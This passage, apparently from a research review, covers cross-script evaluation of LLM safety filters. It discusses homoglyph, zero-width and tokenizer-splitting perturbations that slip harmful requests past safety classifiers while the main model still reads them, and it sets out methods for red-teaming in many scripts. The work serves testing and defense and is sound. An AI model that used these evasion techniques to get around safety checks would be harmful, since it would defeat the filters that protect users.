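The Indic and Tibetan programs searched for the most damaging change, while the Korean ones applied changes without querying the model. An accuracy of 19% after a search and an F1 of 54 without one therefore don't show whether Indic scripts are more fragile than Hangul. Only *CSSBench* measures whether a chat model complies with a harmful request. The other studies measure classification, which matters for filters but doesn't predict whether a chat model will refuse.

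Model age also matters. *SinoGlyphBench* tests the newest models, and the best of them kept more than 90% of its correct decisions under both kinds of alteration, so the large losses seen in older classifiers may not apply to current systems. But several other recent models in the same test lost a third or more of their correct decisions under cross-script substitution, so newer models are not reliably robust.

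None of the six studies included a matched English condition. Most compare altered text with clean text in the same language, which shows that the alterations cause harm but not that Korean or Chinese is more vulnerable than English, where disguised spellings also defeat filters. Adding English sentences alone would not settle this, because it isn't obvious how many changed letters in an English word are equivalent to one changed vowel in a Korean syllable block.

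## Look-alike and invisible characters, and the cost of removing them

Homoglyphs and zero-width characters change what a program reads without changing what a person sees, whereas a Korean reader can see that a letter in a disguised word is wrong. Software can undo most of these changes before a model reads the text, and this works very well in English. But the usual cleaning steps also delete or replace characters that other languages need.

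### The same page in different tokens

If a Cyrillic look-alike replaces the "a" in "bank", the word looks the same in most fonts, but the tokenizer splits it into smaller pieces, as it would a misspelled word. A zero-width space in the middle of the word has the same effect.

Many services run a small safety classifier on each prompt before a larger model answers it. The two usually have different tokenizers, and sometimes only one cleans its input. A WordPiece classifier may turn an altered word into an "unknown" token, while a byte-level model can often work out the word from context. The classifier then scores the request without that word, but the larger model answers the full request. *TokenBreak* (2025) reports that small spelling changes misled classifiers with byte-pair and WordPiece tokenizers but not those with Unigram tokenizers, and that the larger model could still understand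 the text.

CSSBench put zero-width characters into sensitive Chinese words, but most of the other measurements come from detectors of AI-written text. These detectors are again only an analogy for safety classifiers, though they use the same kinds of tokenizers.

### Errors in both directions

Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, ran nine detectors on two English collections of human and AI-written text. They altered both kinds of text, whereas earlier tests usually altered only the AI-written text. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of unaltered human documents. The table shows four detectors' results on RAID, the larger collection, with zero-width characters added.

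| Detector | AI text caught, unaltered | AI text caught, altered | Human text flagged, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 21% | 95% | 98% |
| Binoculars | 74% | 80% | 62% |
| Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-Neo | 69% | 6% | 2% |
| RADAR | 24% | 0% | 0% |

The log-likelihood detector labels nearly everything as AI-written, while RADAR, a trained classifier, labels nearly everything as human. Altering only the AI text would have hidden the first problem, because the log-likelihood detector's AUROC would have risen from 0.752 to 0.996. With both the AI and human text altered, its AUROC was 0.576, not much better than chance.

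The detector probably mistakes altered human text for AI-written text because the alteration repeats the same few invisible bytes, which makes the text more predictable. A perplexity filter could make the opposite error and miss an attack if it scored a prompt without first removing these characters. Using a stronger language model does not solve the problem. Fast-DetectGPT separated unaltered human and AI-written texts better with a pair of Falcon-7B models than with GPT-Neo, but it then flagged 99.9% of the altered human documents.

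*DETECTRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares several such changes in eight languages, altering 15% of the words each time. An insertion repeats a character, a homoglyph change replaces a character with a look-alike, and a zero-width change adds an invisible character. The table gives F1 scores for mDeBERTa, a multilingual classifier trained on labelled examples, and for Binoculars. A detector that classified every text as human-written would score 33.3.

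| Language | mDeBERTa, insertion | mDeBERTa, homoglyph | mDeBERTa, zero-width | Binoculars, insertion | Binoculars, homoglyph | Binoculars, zero-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 31.2 | 27.9 | 30.3 |
| Spanish | 99.3 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 43.4 | 31.0 | 38.4 |
| Portuguese | 99.6 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 48.9 | 32.7 | 40.8 |
| French | 99.1 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 52.1 | 36.4 | 44.5 |
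| German | 99.1 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 42.6 | 37.5 | 38.6 |
| Russian | 97.7 | 98.7 | 98.8 | 55.6 | 34.1 | 45.1 |
| Arabic | 98.4 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 51.8 | 38.1 | 53.3 |
| Chinese | 95.3 | 99.5 | 89.1 | 51.4 | 49.5 | 42.1 |

On unaltered text, Binoculars scored from 66.9 in English to 82.5 in German, so all three changes lowered its scores sharply in every language. Homoglyphs lowered them the most, except in Chinese. English has the lowest scores in the table, but it also started lowest, and homoglyphs lowered its score by 39 points, compared with 48 in Portuguese.

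mDeBERTa lost little except in Chinese, where zero-width characters lowered its score to 89.1. XLM-RoBERTa, a similar classifier, fell to 85.4. With thresholds meant to flag only 1% of human texts, the two scored 76.8 and 69.4. Wu and colleagues don't explain why Chinese is the exception.

The high scores in the other languages may be inflated, because Wu and colleagues altered only the AI-written texts. A classifier that treated any odd character as a sign of AI would score well on this test, but it would also mislabel any human-written text that contained one.

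### An uneven supply of look-alikes

English has far more homoglyphs to offer than most languages. Nemecek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap*, measured this for 40 language varieties in 24 scripts. They were studying watermarks, which hide a signal in finished text by replacing characters with look-alikes or adding invisible ones. If a character *c* has *k*(*c*) possible forms, including itself, the choice among them can hide log₂ *k*(*c*) bits. Weighting each character by its share *p*(*c*) of ordinary text gives the average capacity:

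capacity = Σ *p*(*c*) · log₂ *k*(*c*).

Raising 2 to this power gives a typical number of forms per character.

| Language | Bits per character from look-alikes | Typical number of forms |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.78 | 27.5 |
| Arabic | 3.94 | 15.3 |
| Russian | 3.79 | 13.8 |
| Hindi | 1.47 | 2.8 |
| Korean | 1.38 | 2.6 |
| Chinese, simplified | 0.90 | 1.9 |
| Thai | 0.76 | 1.7 |
| Khmer | 0.57 | 1.5 |

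Invisible characters add about 2.3 bits per character in most scripts. They add only about 1.6 in Arabic and in most Indic scripts, where Nemecek and colleagues left out the two joiners because these change how letters connect. The totals range from 7.09 bits in English to 2.14 in Khmer, and script accounts for 96% of the variation. Among the 11 languages in Latin script, the amount of data and tools available for a language made no detectable difference.

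The English figure includes many forms that a reader would notice, such as full-width and mathematical letters. Counting only characters that Unicode allows in identifiers lowers it from 4.78 bits to 1.42. The Korean figure comes entirely from spaces, digits, punctuation and Latin letters, not from Hangul.

The figures for Chinese and Indic languages are low partly because Unicode's list of confusable characters, which volunteers and experts compile by hand, is sparse for these scripts. The count also leaves out look-alikes made of several characters, such as the split Chinese characters in SinoGlyphBench. A homoglyph test that relies on Unicode's list will therefore be much more severe in English than in Khmer, regardless of how robust the models are.

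### Cleaning English text

Shill and Nandi's cleaning program deletes zero-width characters, replaces look-alikes using a table of 47 pairs, and applies NFKC. It restored 97% of documents byte for byte after zero-width characters had been inserted. The other 3% differed only because NFKC also changed characters in the original. With the thresholds unchanged, cleaning lowered the log-likelihood detector's false accusation rate from 0.985 to 0.010, the rate Shill and Nandi had aimed for on clean text.

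Homoglyphs were harder to repair, and the program restored only 31% of the documents containing them exactly, mainly because its table lacked one look-alike for the capital I. Detection still returned to between 86% and 104% of its normal level. NFKC alone would have done little. Nemecek and colleagues found that it removed 96% of the pairs that Unicode treats as variants of one character, but left 93% of the pairs from different scripts.

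The 47 pairs map 26 Cyrillic letters, 19 Greek letters and two other characters to ASCII. Shill and Nandi chose them to match the substitutions in RAID, so the good result comes from a table built for the attack it was tested against. Unicode's general list, which has 1,861 entries that map to ASCII, removed more of the look-alikes. But it also changed 15% of clean English documents, compared with 3% for the 47-pair table, and increased false accusations for four of the nine detectors. Many of its entries map different characters to the same letter, so a disguised capital I can come back as a lower-case L.

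It also matters when the cleaning takes place. Mady, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, trained a detector on 1.55 million texts and compared four arrangements. The table shows the share of AI-written text it caught in RAID's hidden test, at a false positive rate of 1%:

| Training text | Raw text in use | Cleaned text in use |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 93.8% | 96.6% |
| Cleaned | 79.5% | 94.5% |

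Cleaning text helps when the detector is in use but hurts when applied to the training data. RAID contains altered copies of the same articles, and cleaning turns some of these copies back into exact duplicates, which the researchers then discard. In a sample of 1,892 texts, only 1,223 distinct ones remained. The detector therefore never learns what disguised text looks like, and fails on it if it later receives raw text.

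The better arrangement improved detection for only two of the twelve attack types. Detection rose from 11.1% to 97.0% for homoglyphs and from 1.1% to 97.0% for zero-width spaces, apparently between the worst and the best of the four arrangements. When the deployed detector receives cleaned text, training it on cleaned text loses only two percentage points.

### The same steps in other scripts

Both studies used only English. The program by Mady and colleagues is more aggressive than Shill and Nandi's. After replacing look-alikes, it splits characters into their parts using NFKD normalization, deletes the combining marks, and recombines what is left. It then deletes every Unicode format character, including both joiners and the zero-width space. English text loses little more than accents, such as the one in "café".

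If a program deletes every character that Unicode classes as a mark, the Hindi greeting नमस्ते (*namaste*) loses its virama and its vowel sign for "e" and becomes नमसत, roughly *namasata*.

A common shortcut in Python checks the combining class instead, which is zero for this vowel sign, so it deletes only the virama and produces नमसते, roughly *namasate*. Both versions turn "café" into "cafe", so testing them on accented English words won't reveal the difference.

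Many of the damaged words are still real words, which makes the errors hard to notice. Each row below applies one cleaning step. In the first four rows, the program is assumed to delete all marks.

| Step and language | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Delete marks, Hindi | दिन (day), दीन (poor), दान (gift) | दन for all three |
| Delete marks, Arabic | سأل (he asked) | سال (it flowed) |
| Delete marks, Japanese | かぎ (key) | かき (persimmon) |
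| Delete marks, Russian | мой (my, before a singular noun) | мои (my, before a plural noun) |
| Delete joiners, Persian | نامه‌ای (a letter), نام‌های (names of) | نامهای for both |
| Replace look-alikes, Russian | сор (litter) | cop, in Latin letters |

Everyday Arabic has few vowel marks for the program to delete, but NFKD also separates the hamza, a sign for a glottal stop, from letters such as أ, and the program deletes that too. The program doesn't damage Korean. NFKD splits Korean syllables into jamo, but these are letters, not marks, so the program keeps them and NFC rebuilds the syllables.

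Replacing look-alikes is especially destructive in Russian. The Cyrillic letters that resemble lower-case Latin ones make up about 40% of the letters in ordinary Russian text, so replacing them corrupts Russian words in the same way that the attack corrupts English ones. Most words become a mixture of Cyrillic and Latin letters, and some, like the one in the table, become entirely Latin. Shill and Nandi's replacement table includes the Cyrillic "а", so it would alter practically every Russian document.

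Joiners are common in some languages. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) gives the example of *mi-ravam* ("I go"), whose standard spelling contains a zero-width non-joiner, though informal writers vary in using it. In a survey of Dari speakers in Afghanistan, *Structural Stress and Learned Helplessness in Afghanistan* (2026) found the character in 38% of responses. That study recommends replacing the character with a space before tokenization. This would keep the words for "a letter" and "names of" distinct, whereas deleting the character gives them the same spelling.

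No single rule for joiners suits all Indic languages. *The Right Byte First* (2026) found joiners mainly in the Sinhala, Kannada, Malayalam, Odia and Telugu parts of its multilingual test text. In Sinhala, the "Sri" in "Sri Lanka" is spelled ශ්‍රී. Removing the joiner changes it to ශ්රී, in which the "r" no longer attaches to the letter before it.

In other languages, researchers remove joiners on purpose. *grapheme-kit* (2026), a toolkit for Tamil and Sinhala, deletes them from Tamil, but its rules for Sinhala don't include this step. *Evaluating In-Context Learning and Retrieval Strategies for Devanagari Post-OCR Correction* (2026) removes joiners from model outputs because some models insert them by mistake.

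Zero-width spaces raise a similar problem because they mark possible word or line breaks in Thai, Burmese, Khmer and Japanese. Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026) note this use in *Institutional Books — Enriched Text*, but they deleted the spaces when processing 983,004 digitized books in about 250 languages because text-recognition programs insert them inconsistently. In a Khmer prompt whose writer typed the spaces, deleting them removes word boundaries that are hard to recover.

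### Cleaning by script

Leaving non-Latin text untouched would also cause errors. Persian text often mixes Arabic and Persian forms of the letters *kaf* and *ya*. In the Dari survey, a keyword search that didn't account for this left six categories empty, including the closure of schools, which appeared in 442 responses. NFKC does not merge these letters, so a Persian keyword filter needs its own table to merge them.

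The Unicode Consortium's security guidance, UTS #39, describes script-aware tools for identifiers such as domain names, where a false alarm does less harm than in running text. A mixed-script check looks up the script of each character in a word, ignores characters that belong to no particular script, such as digits, and flags combinations that don't normally occur. It flags "Bank" with a Cyrillic letter but accepts a wholly Russian word, even in an English sentence. The level called Highly Restrictive also permits Latin letters next to Chinese characters, Japanese kana or Hangul.

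A cleaning program could replace look-alikes only in words that fail this check, and convert them to the script of the word's other letters. Ordinary Russian words would stay intact. However, "IT-компания" ("IT company") is normal Russian and mixes Latin and Cyrillic letters. A disguised word written entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes would pass the check. Thai and Chinese don't put spaces between words, so a program that splits text at spaces would check whole clauses.

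UTS #39 also defines a skeleton, a form of the text in which characters that look alike become identical. A filter can compare the skeleton of a prompt with the skeletons of blocked terms and leave the prompt unchanged. Since the filter converts both the prompt and the blocked terms, it can still match a blocked Russian term. The damage Shill and Nandi found with the full list came from giving the detectors the converted text.

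Nemecek and colleagues measured how much hidden capacity survives each step, including invisible characters, averaged over their 40 language varieties:

| Step | What it mainly removes | Capacity left |
|---|---|---|
| NFC | Almost nothing | 99% |
| Mixed-script check, with removal | Letters from another script | 93% |
| NFKC | Full-width and styled variants | 83% |
| Skeleton, keeping invisible characters | Listed look-alikes | 68% |
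| NFC and deletion of zero-width characters | Invisible characters | 51% |

Only a combination of skeletons, compatibility and whitespace folding, and the deletion of invisible characters erased the watermark in every language. These percentages measure how much room there is for hidden information, not how often attacks succeed, but they show which disguises each step would miss.

The mixed-script check was more effective in Indic and Southeast Asian scripts, where it left about 65% of the capacity from look-alikes. In Latin, Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean text, it left 94% to 98%. Bengali look-alikes, for example, come mostly from related scripts such as Tirhuta, which the check flags as foreign, while English has many variants that don't count as foreign.

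Whether to remove a joiner should depend on the characters around it. Unicode's guidance on identifiers allows joiners where they can affect the shape of the text, such as between two Arabic letters that would otherwise connect, or after a virama in an Indic script. A cleaning program could keep joiners in those places and delete them in the middle of an English word.

*Boundless Byte Pair Encoding* (2025) handles combining marks without changing the text, using a pre-tokenization pattern similar to the repaired one that Regmi and colleagues tested. The original text can still be recovered, which is usually impossible after normalization. However, the two spellings of an accented letter still produce different tokens unless the vocabulary treats them alike, so a filter may also need NFC normalization.

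Another option is to use two versions of the text. Lowry-Duda and colleagues store a lightly cleaned version, normalized to NFC with zero-width spaces removed. They create a heavily cleaned version only to check whether two passages match, then discard it. A safety system could similarly give the classifier both the original prompt and a heavily cleaned copy, while the model receives only the original. This would preserve the vowel signs in Hindi prompts for the model while letting the classifier check disguised English words in readable form. However, the classifier would have to run twice, and Hindi copies that lost their vowel signs could cause false alarms, so the threshold for the cleaned copy's score would need to be set on Hindi text.

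## How to run a cross-script robustness evaluation

A filter threshold, a cleaning step or a defense tuned on English needs a new test in every script where people will use it. That test can go wrong in ways that a test in English would not reveal. Most of the controls in this table come from the studies described so far, but none of those studies has all of them.

| Step | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
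| Write one language in two scripts | Blaming the script for a difference between languages |
| Run the same text through several tokenizers | Blaming the script for a fault of one tokenizer |
| Use parallel prompts that native speakers have checked | Measuring bad translation |
| Count edits in grapheme clusters and match them by readability | Comparing light damage in one script with heavy damage in another |
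| Include both generic Unicode changes and changes native to the script | Testing only the disguises that suit Latin letters |
| Adapt the attack and the defense to each script | Mistaking a badly aimed attack for robustness |
| Set thresholds on harmless text in each script | Mistaking a misplaced threshold for a useless filter |
| Check that the model understands the altered prompt | Mistaking confusion for safety |
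| Validate the judge in each language | Reporting the judge's mistakes as the model's |
| Fix the sample size and the comparisons in advance | Mistaking chance for a finding |

### One language in two scripts

Comparing Hindi with English changes the language, the script and the tokens. Serbian lets a researcher change the script without changing the language, because its speakers use both Latin and Cyrillic and the letters correspond almost perfectly. *Linear Script Representations in Speech Foundation Models Enable Zero-Shot Transliteration* (2026) uses rule-based converters for Serbian and for traditional and simplified Chinese. It is safest to convert in the unambiguous direction, which for Serbian is Cyrillic to Latin. The Cyrillic letter њ always becomes "nj" in Latin, but a Latin "nj" is occasionally two separate letters, as in *injekcija* ("injection"). Several traditional Chinese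 characters can likewise share one simplified form, so converting from simplified to traditional can be ambiguous.

Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, used 30 Serbian sentences to study how five Gemma models represent text in Latin and Cyrillic. Karne measured the Jaccard similarity between the sets of internal features active at the last token. The same sentence in the two scripts scored 0.58 on average, a paraphrase in the same script about 0.54, and an unrelated sentence in the other script 0.28. The Latin and Cyrillic versions of a sentence had similar token counts, so the script changed while fragmentation stayed about the same.

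Verma et al. and Bin Safi got nearly the opposite result with romanized Hindi. Different methods may explain some of the disagreement, but Serbian text is also common in both scripts, whereas formal Hindi is nearly all in Devanagari. A Serbian test measures the effect of changing scripts when the model handles both well, and a model that passes it may still fail on romanized Hindi. Teams should run both tests if they can.

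A team can predict how a characters-per-token filter will behave by running one text through several tokenizers and counting the tokens, which takes seconds. Measuring how the tokenizer affects a model's behavior is harder because every chat model comes with its own tokenizer. The matched models that Altıntaş and colleagues trained suit tests of filters and comprehension, but they have no safety training and learned from text in only five languages. A team that has to use ordinary chat models should call the factor "model" instead of "tokenizer", since the models also differ in training. It can then give one model the same text split into different tokens to test whether token boundaries matter for that model.

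### Prompts that mean the same thing

Native speakers need to check translated prompts for script, names and local law as well as grammar. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by AI safety institutes and other government bodies, which used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to test two open models in ten languages. Machine translation into Cantonese often drifted into Mandarin and simplified characters. Some translated prompts kept English names, and this mix of languages would spoil a test of script. Annotators judged one request to infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* harmless under Canadian law, because the copyright had expired in Canada.

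Automatic checks can remove more prompts on some topics than on others. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) translated parts of harmful requests into Chinese or Spanish and had language models check the results. Of 300 sampled requests, 190 remained. None of the 45 about copyright remained, and only 3 of the 20 about chemical and biological harm did, partly because the checking model often returned no verdict on them. A report should therefore list what the checks removed. If a prompt fails in one script, the team should remove it from the others too, so that every script has the same requests.

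Native writers, not translators, should write some of the harmless prompts, because translation can remove the ambiguity that causes filters to flag harmless text by mistake. The team should also record whether the text is in composed or decomposed form, since this changes the tokens but not what annotators see.

### Edits that cost readers the same effort

The Hindi word किताब ("book") has five code points but three grapheme clusters, so one wrong vowel sign changes 20% of its code points and 33% of its clusters. *grapheme-kit* reports that ordinary text has 0.59 clusters per code point in Telugu, 0.62 in Hindi, 0.99 in Arabic and 1.00 in French. A budget of "10% of characters" counted in code points can therefore change a much larger share of what readers see in Telugu than in French.

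Counting grapheme clusters requires a library that finds them correctly. *grapheme-kit* shows that common libraries split joined letters in the Tamil and Sinhala names for Sri Lanka. A report should name the library used and its Unicode version.

The number of changed clusters does not measure how much harder a text becomes to read. Changing one jamo in a Korean syllable and replacing the whole syllable each count as one changed cluster, but the first harms readability much less. Even in English, the number of changed letters is a poor guide to readability. *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* (Seth, Stureborg et al., 2023) replaced letters in English words with look-alikes from many scripts. A simple model based on just the share of letters changed and the distance between the letters and their look-alikes matched the researchers' legibility judgments only 56.7% of the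 time.

Their annotators saw two altered versions of a word, without the original, and chose the more legible one or answered "both" or "neither". At least two of three annotators agreed on 92.7% of the pairs. These choices rank edits within a language, but they can't show that a Hindi edit is as hard to read as a Korean one. That requires a measure that is comparable across languages, such as the share of prompts that native readers restore correctly.

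A workable procedure is to change one, two, four or eight clusters in different prompts, ask readers to write out the originals, and plot the share they get right. The budget for a script is the largest number of edits at which readers still restore 95% of prompts. A second threshold, such as 80%, shows whether the ranking of scripts depends on how heavily the prompts are altered. Readers need to see whole prompts, because context helps them recover words, and each reader should see only one version of a prompt.

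Readers don't notice zero-width characters or perfect homoglyphs, so a readability limit doesn't restrict how many an attack can use. These edits need their own budget, such as one changed cluster in ten, and their own column in the results. The test should also include other edits, because many scripts have far fewer look-alikes than Latin, and generic Unicode changes don't cover script-specific disguises such as split Chinese characters.

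### Attacks and defenses tuned to the script

A failed attack is evidence of robustness only if the attack was a serious attempt. Atil and colleagues reused one GPT-4o template for every model and language, so its low success in some cells may mean only that it suited them badly. The defense has settings of its own to adapt, including its replacement characters, its edit rate and the refusal phrases its judge looks for. Crossing the two gives four conditions:

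| Attack | Defense | What the success rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned on English | Tuned on English | How far the English result carries over unchanged |
| Adapted to the script | Tuned on English | The risk to users if nobody adjusts the defense |
| Tuned on English | Adapted to the script | Whether the adapted defense still stops ordinary English attacks |
| Adapted to the script | Adapted to the script | How well the method can work in that script |

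The team should put the same effort into each script, for both the attack and the defense, measured by the number of model queries, restarts and settings tried. The adapted attack should also take the defense into account, since real attackers will. As a control, the team should run each attack on the undefended model. If the attack rarely succeeds there, the experiment tests the model and the attack but provides almost no evidence about the defense.

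### Thresholds for each script

To set a filter's threshold, evaluators usually score harmless text and choose the value at which the filter flags, say, 1% of it. This text must be separate from the test prompts, or the measured false positive rate will be too low. It should also resemble what users type, because a threshold set on encyclopedia articles may not suit short questions.

A threshold set from a small sample is unreliable. If a team uses the highest of 100 harmless scores as its threshold, the filter will flag about 1% of new harmless prompts on average, but the true rate will be between 0.05% and 3% for 90% of such samples. With the tenth highest of 1,000 scores, that range narrows to between 0.5% and 1.6%. This calculation doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed, so it applies to every script and tokenizer.

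The same approach can improve defenses that work inside the model. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) fitted a small classifier to a model's activations using a few examples in each target language. For most combinations of model and language, the model became better at refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

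An evaluation should report attack success, false positives and the loss of ordinary performance together, because a filter that blocks every Bengali prompt has an attack success rate of zero, and a perturbation defense that turns Bengali into nonsense may come close to zero. All three should also be measured without the defense as a baseline. In *TukaBench*, models often refused around half of the harmless prompts even in English, so counting every refusal as a false positive caused by the defense would greatly overstate its false positive rate.

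### Whether the model understood

An answer can lack harmful content without being a refusal. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* audited 200 such answers in Chinese and Hindi, from models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and classified only 40.0% as real refusals. In another 51.5%, the model declined because of the language of the retrieved page or the answer, or failed to produce a usable answer. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), which covers Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, recommends reporting comprehension alongside every measure of refusal or harm.

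Bin Safi's multiple-choice test is a good way to check comprehension. The wrong options were requests with similar wording and length, and the correct one appeared in each of the four positions in turn, because small models often favor one letter. In another condition, the correct option was an exact copy of the text above it. A model that fails this can't handle the format, and 6 of the 18 combinations of model and rewriting failed. For romanized text, she repeated the test with English options so that models couldn't answer by matching sounds. They still chose correctly 47.0% to 75.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

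Each answer then goes into one of four categories: refused, complied, off topic or unusable. How a study treats the last two can change its conclusion. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), GPT-4o labelled 94 of a Llama model's 311 Swahili answers invalid, but none of its English answers. The share of Swahili answers that were unsafe was 41% with the invalid answers in the denominator and 59% without them.

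Comparing only the prompts the model understood is useful as an extra analysis, as long as the main table includes every prompt. If the model understood 190 of 200 requests in English but only 90 in Hindi, the Hindi set probably contains the simpler ones, so the two rates describe different kinds of requests.

Output limits can cause a similar problem. Zhou, Yao and colleagues found that a limit of 1,024 tokens cut off 10.0% of one model's answers, and that this rate varied by 6.8 percentage points with the languages in the prompt. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the rate was 0.8%. A fixed limit allows much less text in a script that takes five tokens for every English one, so the report should give the share of answers cut off for each script.

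### Judges in each language

Most studies use a language model as a judge to label the answers. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that did this in several languages or in languages with little data. Eight never compared the judge with a reference, 15 relied on a single family of models, and some validated the judge only in English, where it least needed checking.

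A biased judge can create a difference between scripts where none exists. If the true attack success rate is *p*, and the judge recognizes a share *a* of the successful attacks and a share *b* of the failed ones, the measured rate is

measured rate = *p* · *a* + (1 − *p*) · (1 − *b*).

In an invented example, the true rate is 10% in both English and Telugu. The judge's measured rate is 11.3% in English, where *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.98, and 17% in Telugu, where *a* = 0.80 and *b* = 0.90. A team that has estimated *a* and *b* from human labels can solve the equation for *p* and recover 10% in both languages.

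Agreement is usually reported as Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (*p_o* − *p_e*) / (1 − *p_e*),

where *p_o* is the observed agreement and *p_e* the chance agreement. Kappa can mislead when nearly all answers have the same label. Two of Bin Safi's judges agreed on 95.0% of Arabic answers and only 76.7% of Arabizi ones, but the kappas were 0.64 and 0.53, because almost all the Arabic answers engaged with the request. *RupeeBias* (2026) uses an adjusted version for this reason, which for two labels is 2*p_o* − 1. It gives 0.90 for Arabic and 0.53 for Arabizi. Reporting raw agreement and the full table of labels beside kappa avoids the problem.

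Several recent studies give figures for comparison. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) had native speakers review refusal and compliance labels in Indic languages. *IndicSafe* (2026) compared GPT-4o with 18 bilingual annotators on 3,000 answers, and *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026) had two people label 300 Bengali answers.

| Study | Language | Judge against people |
|---|---|---|
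| Bin Safi | Arabic and English pairs | κ 0.76–0.88 |
| Bin Safi | Hindi pair | κ 0.59–0.70 |
| *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* | Hindi | κ 0.91 |
| *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* | Bengali | κ 0.87 |
| *IndicSafe* | Average over languages | κ 0.63 |
| *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* | Bengali | κ 0.56 and 0.67 |
| Vij and colleagues | Japanese | 18.9% disagreement |
| Vij and colleagues | Korean | 6.7% disagreement |

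The highest figures may be inflated, because the reviewers in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* saw the judge's label before deciding. The two people in the Bengali study agreed at only 0.59, so a judge that reaches 0.6 there does about as well as a person. A team should therefore have at least two people label the same answers and compare the judge's score with the level of agreement between them, not with a fixed cutoff. Vij and colleagues found that the judge went wrong most often when an answer opened with a warning but then gave harmful details, so the sample should include many such answers.

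The number of distinct prompts matters more than the number of labels. The native speakers in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* reviewed 320 labels per language, but these covered only 16 prompts. In Telugu, four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 disagreements.

Adding more LLM judges does not replace the need for human labels. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found substantial disagreement between judges, though less on clear signals such as refusal. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) points out that judges may be consistently wrong even when they give the same verdict in every language.

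### How many prompts

Rare events take large samples. Suppose a filter flags 1% of harmless prompts in one script and 3% in another. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning that four out of five such studies would detect the difference, the number of prompts needed in each script is

*n* = [1.96 · √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

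Here *p*₁ = 0.01, *p*₂ = 0.03 and their average *p̄* = 0.02. The bracketed term is 0.554 and its square is 0.307. Dividing that by (*p*₁ − *p*₂)² = 0.0004 gives about 770 harmless prompts per script. Fisher's exact test, which is more conservative with small counts, needs about 865. With 200 prompts per script, a common size in this literature, a study would miss the difference at least 70% of the time.

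Parallel prompts can reduce the number needed. If every prompt the filter flags in one script is also flagged in the other, about 390 pairs are enough. If the two sets of flagged prompts don't overlap, pairing doesn't reduce the number. Since nobody knows the overlap in advance, planning for 770 is safer.

A study of many scripts also makes many comparisons. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false finding. Holm's method limits this risk by sorting the *p*-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next below 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. Zhou, Yao and colleagues used this method on 190 requests. Three differences of about 5.3 percentage points were not significant after correction for six tests, while a difference of 13.7 points in a later, exploratory analysis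 was still significant after correction for twelve. With ten comparisons, the strictest threshold is 0.005, which raises the sample needed to distinguish a 1% rate from a 3% rate from 770 to about 1,300 per script.

The evaluation should report the worst script's rate beside the average, because a filter that blocks 2% of prompts on average may block 15% in one script. But the highest of many estimates tends to be too high. If 12 scripts all have a true rate of 2% and the team tests 200 prompts in each, the highest estimate will be 3.5% or more about three times in four. One remedy is to pick the worst script using half of the prompts and estimate its rate on the other half.

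### A worked design with invented numbers

Serbian and Uzbek both appear in Latin and in Cyrillic, so they allow a full crossing of two languages, two scripts and two tokenizers. Suppose two models differ only in their tokenizers, and a perplexity filter runs on each with a threshold set on English. All the figures in this table are invented. They give the share of harmless prompts that the filter flags:

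| Language | Script | Tokenizer A | Tokenizer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian | Latin | 2% | 2% |
| Serbian | Cyrillic | 10% | 3% |
| Uzbek | Latin | 4% | 4% |
| Uzbek | Cyrillic | 12% | 5% |

Uzbek is two points higher than Serbian in every cell, so the effect of language is the same whatever the script and tokenizer. The effect of script is not. Switching Serbian from Latin to Cyrillic adds eight points with tokenizer A and one with tokenizer B. The difference between these differences is the interaction:

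(10 − 2) − (3 − 2) = 7 percentage points.

Cyrillic adds 4.5 points on average across the two tokenizers, but that average doesn't describe either one. Tokenizer A handles Cyrillic badly at this threshold, and a team that tested only Latin text would have found no difference between A and B. The interaction is also seven points in Uzbek, so it is probably not caused by something peculiar to Serbian. If the filter had flagged 20% of Uzbek Cyrillic prompts with tokenizer A, the Uzbek interaction would have been 15 points, and the team would have had to look for a cause specific to Uzbek, such as a shortage of Uzbek Cyrillic in the training data.

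An interaction is less precise than a single difference because it combines four uncertain numbers. The Serbian result would be 7 ± 2.8 points with 770 separate prompts per cell, and 7 ± 5.5 points with 200. Detecting an interaction takes roughly twice as many prompts per cell as detecting a simple difference of the same size.

Whether there is an interaction can also depend on the scale. If Cyrillic raised the rate from 1% to 3% with one tokenizer and from 5% to 15% with the other, the increases would differ by eight percentage points, but the rate would triple in both cases. The team should choose between differences and ratios before seeing the results.

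### A version for a small team

A small team can cut languages and conditions before it cuts harmless prompts. One manageable design uses English and Serbian, with the Serbian in both scripts, and two open models:

- For the filter, 770 harmless prompts in each of the three versions, and about 1,000 other harmless texts per version to set the threshold.
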